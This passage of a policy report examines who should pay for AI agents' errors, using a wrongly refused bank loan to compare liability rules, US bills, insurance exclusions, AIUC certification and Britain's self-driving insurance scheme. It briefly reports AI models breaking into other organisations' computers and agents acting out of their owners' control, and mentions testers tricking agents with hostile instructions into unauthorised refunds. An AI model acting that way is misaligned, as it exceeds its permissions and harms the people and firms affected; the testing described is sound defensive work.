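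Under the employee rule, a bank could not defend itself by citing its agent's average accuracy. A delivery driver who runs a red light is negligent even if he has had a perfect record for twenty years, and his employer pays. Likewise, a bank whose agent reads 99.9 per cent of bank statements correctly would be liable for errors in the other 0.1 per cent if a careful person would have read them correctly.

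The rule is harder to apply to mistakes that no person would make, or to tasks that no person could do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that vicarious liability may depend on whether the harm was foreseeable, which is hard to judge when software behaves unpredictably. Under agency law, specialists must also take more care. If courts held specialised agents, such as medical ones, to a higher standard than general-purpose agents, large developers might stop making them and leave the work to smaller companies with fewer resources.

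Under the employee rule, the baker could recover only as much as if a human officer had made the mistake. That could be nothing, because American banks often owe loan applicants no general duty of care. The rule also makes only the deployer liable, even though the provider is best placed to fix a model that misreads statements at fifty banks.

### Judging software that has no intentions

Some legal rules depend on what a person intended. Fraud requires a deliberate falsehood, and intentional discrimination requires a motive. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that such rules leave a gap when a company replaces people with AI, because software has no intentions to prove. They want the law to apply objective standards to the people and companies behind the software. A court would ask whether they had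 taken reasonable precautions, or would treat them as if they had intended the results a reasonable person would expect.

Suppose a bank's AI agent falsely tells borrowers that a loan has no early repayment fee. A salesperson who knowingly said this would be committing fraud. But the law does not treat the agent as knowing anything, and no bank employee wrote the statement. Under an objective standard, a borrower could win by showing that the bank took too little care to prevent false statements.

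The law has good reason to punish deliberate fraud more heavily than a careless mistake, and the main worry about objective standards is that they would erase that difference by treating every faulty agent as a fraudster. They are therefore easier to defend as a basis for compensation than for prison sentences. A court applying them also faces the same problem as with the Hand formula, because it must decide how much care was reasonable without knowing how often the agent errs.

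### A safe harbour for documented testing

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it follows specified steps. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a version in which companies get immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. The immunity is meant to make companies more willing to share their test results, because they would have nothing to fear from them. Workday's successful effort to keep its bias tests confidential suggests that this is a real advantage.

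Some state proposals would protect companies that follow a risk framework published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* A federal bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would give developers immunity when licensed professionals, such as doctors, use their products. To qualify, developers would have to publish key design specifications and a model card, which summarises what a model can do and where it fails, PYMNTS reported. A patient could still sue the doctor, but the doctor might have to pay any damages alone.

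Full immunity would weaken incentives that are already too weak. Suppose the firm in the invented example could escape all liability by spending $100,000 on documented tests. It would have good reason to run them, since its errors cost it $680,000. But no further safeguard would save it money, even one that cost $50,000 and prevented $1 million of harm. People injured by errors that the tests missed would get no compensation.

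A narrower safe harbour could remove the penalty that firms now face for looking for their own errors. If the firm reviewed its decisions and told the victims, so that half the errors came to light instead of a tenth, its expected bill would rise from $0.68 million to $3.4 million. A law that multiplied damages could lower the multiple as more errors came to light, in this case from ten to two. The firm would then pay the same total whether or not it looked, and more of the money would go to people it had harmed. Testing would reduce only the damages added on top of compensation.

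The report by Americans for Responsible Innovation also considers a fund that pays victims without proof of fault, which could be much faster than a lawsuit. But companies would have no financial reason to be careful unless their contributions depended on the harm they caused, and victims would still have to know that something had gone wrong.

### Should the provider or the deployer pay?

Liability does most good when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm. With AI agents, that is often two companies.

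A provider can look for rare faults across all its customers' records, while the bank can test the complete system with its own lending rules and applicants' scanned statements, which the provider may never see.

Deployers normally decide what an agent is allowed to do, so they should be liable for harm that a sensible limit would have prevented, even if the error came from the model.

Either the user of an agent or its developer may be better able to pay for its errors. A bank can usually afford to compensate a baker, while the start-up that built the bank's agent may have almost no assets. A small clinic that rents an agent from one of the world's largest companies is less able to pay than that company. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether users such as small businesses, with little or no technical expertise, should bear all the risks of AI errors.

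The simplest rule for victims lets them claim the full amount from either company and leaves the two to divide it. How they divide it still affects which safeguards they buy. Suppose the law has restored full damages, and the bank and the provider each pay half. If a safeguard that only the bank can install prevents $5 million of harm, it saves the bank $2.5 million. The bank will buy it for $2 million but not for $3 million, although it is worth buying at either price. A court can reduce this problem by giving the larger share to whichever company could have prevented the error more cheaply, and the companies can do the same in their contract.

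The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025, would hold developers primarily responsible by applying product liability to AI systems. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This would spare small businesses, but it could also release a bank that gave a decent agent far too much authority, unless a court called that misuse.

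A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, goes further. It would make the few companies that build the most advanced models strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm. Deployers would not be liable. This allocation is sensible for a disaster that starts inside a model, but the bill would not cover ordinary decisions about loans and jobs.

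### California and Colorado

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Californian bank therefore couldn't use this defence against the baker.

AB 316 bars the bank from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it does not create a new right to sue. The baker still has to prove duty, carelessness and causation, and the bank can still argue that somebody else was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. If no adequate test existed, the argument about foreseeability may persuade a court just as well as the one the law bars.

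Colorado has tried to prevent harm rather than assign liability for it. In 2024 it passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, which required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by algorithms. Companies that followed a recognised risk framework could use that in their defence. Legislators postponed the law, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one on automated decisions.

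The new law, due to apply from January 2027, drops the general duty of care. It mainly requires that people be told when a system is helping to decide about them, get an explanation of adverse decisions, and have a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review. The state attorney general enforces it, so people cannot use it to claim compensation.

This change may be better than it looks for errors that would otherwise stay hidden. An applicant who was refused a mortgage because an agent misread a payslip could see the wrong figure and have it corrected within weeks. The old duty of care would have covered only discrimination, and a misread payslip is usually just a mistake. But companies no longer have to look for patterns that no single applicant could notice.

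### The White House prefers lawsuits to rules

The Trump administration has opposed most new AI rules and says the threat of lawsuits will keep companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

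The case for this policy is that a regulator has to guess in advance which precautions are worthwhile, whereas a company that expects to pay for harm will look for them itself. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) says liability gives companies a reason to find and fix risks before release. But this works only if companies expect to pay for most of the harm, and the firm in the invented example expects to pay for less than 7 per cent.

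Existing law may also be weaker than the administration assumes. Legal experts told Eastland that there are few precedents on who pays for damage caused by an agent that is out of its owner's control, or on how careful a developer must be. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. Stanciuc quotes Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

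Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is more hopeful about civil law. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law could adapt to AI agents and that the Federal Trade Commission could use its existing power against unfair and deceptive practices, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

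Relying on lawsuits also requires the government to let people sue. A Senate draft from September 2026 would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, also combines a duty of care for developers and deployers with limits on state rules. It may leave general state consumer protection law largely intact, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The wording of these limits matters because federal law removed most of the claims against UnitedHealth before any court considered whether its denials were wrong.

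### The Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act

Two proposals from October 2026 deal directly with AI agents. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking law. The day before, Hawley had held a hearing on incidents in which AI companies' models broke into other organisations' computers.

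According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would make an operator liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and state attorneys general could bring cases.

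This is close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend, since a developer's liability would depend on whether it took reasonable precautions, not on what the software intended. It also makes the worry about blame most serious, because Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. "Should have known" is a normal standard for making a company pay compensation, but a low one for imprisoning somebody.

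The other proposal is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 7 October as a discussion draft, which invites comments before a bill is formally introduced. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc says developers would be responsible for harm by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care, which amounts to strict liability.

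The Hawley–Murphy bill would not help the baker, because it concerns hacking and the bank's agent misread a bank statement. The CLAIM Act is more promising because it describes third parties like the baker, who has no contract with the company that built the agent. But it would help only if the final version covers purely financial losses, and it is aimed at developers, although the bank decided to let the agent refuse loans by itself. The baker would also have to discover the misread figure before suing anyone, and Colorado's duty to explain refusals helps more with that than either federal proposal.

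## Insurance for AI agents' decisions

A company that may have to pay for an AI agent's errors can buy insurance, which gives the insurer a reason to find out how often the agent errs. However, many large insurers are securing the right to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, while a few specialist insurers sell separate cover for agents that meet their requirements.

### From test results to a premium

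An insurer sets a premium to cover the claims it expects to pay, its running costs and a margin for uncertainty. In the earlier invented example, a firm's agent makes 100,000 decisions a year and does $20,000 of harm with each wrong one. If the agent has made no errors in 3,000 independent test cases, its error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 100 errors and $2 million of harm a year. If it made no errors in 30,000 cases, those limits would fall to 10 errors and $200,000. An insurer that charged for the worst case compatible with the tests would then cut the premium by $1.8 million, so the firm should be willing to pay up to about $67 for each of the 27,000 extra tests.

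That calculation assumes every error leads to a claim. If victims discover only 1 error in 10, the extra tests reduce the insurer's worst case by $180,000, and the firm would pay less than $7 for each test. Hidden errors therefore make good test evidence less valuable to an insurer.

Slow feedback also stops the insurer from checking its prices. A motor insurer hears about most crashes within weeks and can correct a bad price at the next renewal. If claims against a lending agent take five years to arrive, an insurer that has received none after one year still knows almost nothing about whether its price was right. Insurers normally set aside money for losses that nobody has reported yet, and they estimate the amount from how late past claims arrived. AI agents have little claims history, and the bank may have replaced the model several times before the claims arrive.

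The size of a typical claim is uncertain too. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the think tank CSIS, compares the C$812 that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. It also cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, which found that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. One problem is that insurers know much less than their customers about which models the customers run and how carefully, so the firms with the worst agents are the most eager to buy cover.

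### An error in 2026 and a claim in 2031

Suppose the bank's agent misreads the baker's statement and refuses the loan in 2026. The baker learns of the error in 2031 and sues, and the law allows the claim. Whether an insurer pays depends on which of two kinds of policy the bank bought.

An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, however late the claim arrives. Under this type of policy, the bank's 2026 insurer would pay, even if the bank had since changed insurers. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during the policy year, so the bank would need a policy in force in 2031. That policy would also have to cover errors made in 2026, because claims-made policies usually exclude errors made before an agreed "retroactive date".

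| What the bank does after 2026 | Occurrence policy from 2026 | Claims-made policies |
|---|---|---|
| Renews the same cover every year | The 2026 insurer pays | The 2031 insurer pays |
| Accepts an AI exclusion in 2028 and keeps it | The 2026 insurer pays | Nobody pays |
| Changes insurer in 2029, with cover only for later errors | The 2026 insurer pays | Nobody pays |
| Stops buying cover in 2029 | The 2026 insurer pays | Nobody pays, unless the bank bought extra time to report claims |

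The occurrence policy is better for errors that surface late, but the bank probably doesn't have one that covers the baker's loss. In the United States, general liability policies are usually occurrence policies, but they mainly cover physical injury and property damage. For a customer's financial loss, the bank would rely on professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, which is usually claims-made.

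Insurers have good reason to prefer claims-made policies, which let them raise the price or withdraw once they learn that a risk is worse than they thought. Under occurrence policies, they had to pay for asbestos illnesses that appeared decades after exposure, even though they had priced those policies before they understood the danger. With claims-made cover, the bank bears the risk that insurers will learn of a common fault before the bank's own victims do. The bank can reduce that risk by looking for errors early, because many claims-made policies let a customer report a known problem so that the current policy covers later claims about it.

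### The exclusions of January 2026

Most liability policies used to say nothing about AI, and so covered it by default. Insurers call this "silent AI", as Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced three exclusions that insurers can choose to add:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel and some invasions of privacy.
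- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work.

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) defines as a trained system "with the ability to create content or responses". This definition clearly covers an agent built on a language model, and it would not cover a rule-based system like MiDAS. It is less clear whether it covers a credit-scoring formula, since an insurer could argue that a score is a response.

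A contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary building job could lose insurance cover for a later claim that the estimate contributed to, even if AI was not the main cause of the harm, according to Rosanes (2026) in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

By April 2026, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed with state regulators to use the ISO forms or their own versions (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Regulators approved more than 80 per cent of such requests, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information.

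A filing permits an insurer to use an exclusion, but AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own, CSIS notes. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state filing records by the end of July, of which 2,369 were in force. These are counts of filing records, not policies, contrary to the headline on one of Rosanes's articles. An executive at Verisk, ISO's parent company, did not know how many insurers were adopting the forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

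The ISO exclusions make little difference to the baker, because a general liability policy would not normally cover the baker's loss anyway. W.R. Berkley's broader exclusion matters more because it is meant for professional liability policies, as well as policies for directors and for managers of benefit plans. CSIS reports that this exclusion bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the bank could lose its cover over an allegation alone. The hotel chain is better placed, since insurance against employment claims generally still covers discrimination by AI hiring tools.

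John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, opposes broad exclusions and reports "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The scarcity of claims is some evidence that insurers are overreacting, though there would probably be few claims at this stage even if agents were making many errors. In July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

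### What a specialist insurer asks for

Some insurers cover AI explicitly. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays if a system's measured performance falls below an agreed level, without waiting for a lawsuit. This would suit a bank's loan approvals better than its refusals, because the bank can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), based in San Francisco, sells up to $50 million of insurance per customer for AI agents. It also writes AIUC-1, a standard for agents, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026 with its *Response to Consultation*, a submission on how financial firms should adopt AI. To follow the standard, companies limit the data and tools an agent can use, test it before release, keep logs and plan for failures.

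The standard also calls for outside tests at least every three months. Testers look for harmful answers (including biased ones), answers outside the agent's job, invented information and unsafe use of tools. They also try to trick the agent with hostile instructions. In one of AIUC's examples, they check whether an agent can make a refund that nobody authorised. Sensiba, an audit firm, says an auditor must review the agent's code, settings and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it is certified. The voice-software company ElevenLabs had to get certified before it could insure its voice agents, according to LRQA, another assessment firm.

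Accredited auditors examine the company's controls, but AIUC writes, runs and grades the technical tests and issues the certificate. It also sells the insurance that passing makes available. The company seeking certification chooses its own auditor, and Zeltser warns that auditors who compete for repeat business may look less closely. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Board and did not ask the Board to require any particular certificate. It also warned that relying on a few testing firms could create false confidence across many companies at once.

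A reasonable argument for letting an insurer do the testing is that an insurer that certifies a bad agent has to pay the claims, while an auditor gets paid whether or not the agent later fails. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's Kvist compares AIUC's role to independent crash tests for cars. Researchers can compare crash-test ratings with real crashes, but there appears to be no public loss data showing that agents certified under AIUC-1 cause fewer claims.

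An insurer would need many customers to tell whether certification reduces claims. If 2 per cent of firms with uncertified agents faced a claim each year, and certification halved that rate, the insurer would need about 2,300 firms in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. Even then, certification might not be the cause, because careful firms may be more likely to seek it and might have faced fewer claims anyway.

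Testing to the standard also catches some errors better than others. A test of unsafe tool use might well have exposed PocketOS's access token, but it would not catch a wrongful refusal. A bank can add misread statements to the risks that outsiders test, but it has to identify that risk itself.

### Britain pays the victim first

Britain has a scheme for self-driving cars under which victims don't have to work out who was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

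Suppose a self-driving car injures a cyclist in Leeds. The cyclist has to show that the car was driving itself and caused the accident, but not that its software was defective or that anyone was careless. The car's insurer pays the cyclist, though it can pay less if the cyclist was partly to blame. It then argues with the manufacturer over whether the software was at fault. If nobody else is liable, the insurer bears the loss. Britain has had so little self-driving traffic that these rules are almost untested.

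A similar scheme for loans would need a way for applicants to learn about errors, because a baker who is wrongly refused a loan sees only the refusal, while a cyclist knows about a collision. The bank or its insurer would have to re-examine refusals and tell people about the errors, and the refusal letter would have to name the insurer.

The law would also have to define an error that an insurer could identify without a trial, such as a misread bank statement. The insurer could apply the bank's own lending rules to the correct figure and pay if the result changed from refusal to approval.

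Hiring is harder because applicants compete for the same job. If the hotel chain's agent wrongly rejects 30 good applicants for one post worth £24,000, at most one of them would have got it. Compensating each of them in full would cost £720,000. If the insurer assumed they had equal chances and ignored everyone else who applied, it could pay each of them £800. Giving each a fixed payment and reconsidering their application might be fairer than either approach, and much cheaper to administer.

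Lawmakers would also have to extend the British scheme, which covers death, injury and property damage, to financial loss, and make sure the insurer could recover its payout from someone. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Britain's insurers can claim from anyone who was liable to the victim, but an AI provider often isn't liable to a borrower who is refused a loan. Unless the law changed, the bank's insurer would usually bear the whole loss, and the provider would have less reason to fix the model.

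### Should insurance be compulsory?

A scheme in which the insurer pays first works only if there is an insurer, which is why most countries make drivers buy cover. The same argument applies to a start-up that sells AI lending agents and has almost no assets, because without insurance its victims could win in court and still get nothing. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend compulsory cover for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some of its harms. They argue that premiums tied to safety standards would reward careful developers, and that insurance lets small firms take on risks they could not bear alone.

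A serious objection is that many agents can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $5 million loss in a year. It expects to pay $50 million a year. If the losses are independent, a reserve of $100 million will be enough in all but about 2 years in 1,000. If holding that reserve costs 5 per cent a year, each bank's annual share of expected losses and reserve costs is $55,000.

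Now suppose all the banks use the same model, which fails either for all of them or for none. The expected loss is still $50 million, but it comes from a 1 per cent chance of losing $5 billion. Holding that much in reserve costs $250 million a year, and each bank's share rises to $300,000. Real failures would fall between these extremes. An insurer can limit how many customers it accepts with the same model, but if most banks use one of a few models, somebody has to bear the shared risk. CSIS wants the federal government to cover the most extreme losses, as it does for terrorism. That would keep premiums affordable, but unless the government charged for this cover, banks would have less reason to avoid the model everyone else uses.

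Insurers also cap their payouts. As many as 40,000 people might have had claims over Michigan's fraud findings. At the settlement's average of $6,250 each, compensating them all would have cost $250 million, five times the maximum cover that AIUC offers a single customer. OpenAI is reportedly covered for up to $300 million, although its potential liabilities run into billions. Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some compensation, but after a large failure they might have to share a capped payout.

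If the law requires insurance for an AI agent and insurers refuse to sell it, the requirement effectively bans the agent. That may be right for an agent nobody can test, but it would let insurers decide which agents are allowed without a legislature examining each case. Lawmakers could instead require insurers to share the customers none of them would choose to cover, as many American states do with high-risk drivers.

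Finally, a bank may take less care once an insurer pays for its errors. Insurers usually respond by making customers pay the first part of each claim, or by raising premiums after a bad year. Both methods depend on claims, so they work poorly when errors stay hidden. An insurer can also require precautions, but the academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work CSIS discusses, concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security.

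An insurer has good reason to ask for a review that catches a misread statement within days, because the bank can correct the error before the baker loses much. It has much less reason to ask the bank to re-examine last year's refusals and write to anyone wrongly refused, because each letter could prompt a claim that would otherwise never be made. A law that made insurance compulsory would therefore have to require reviews of past refusals separately.
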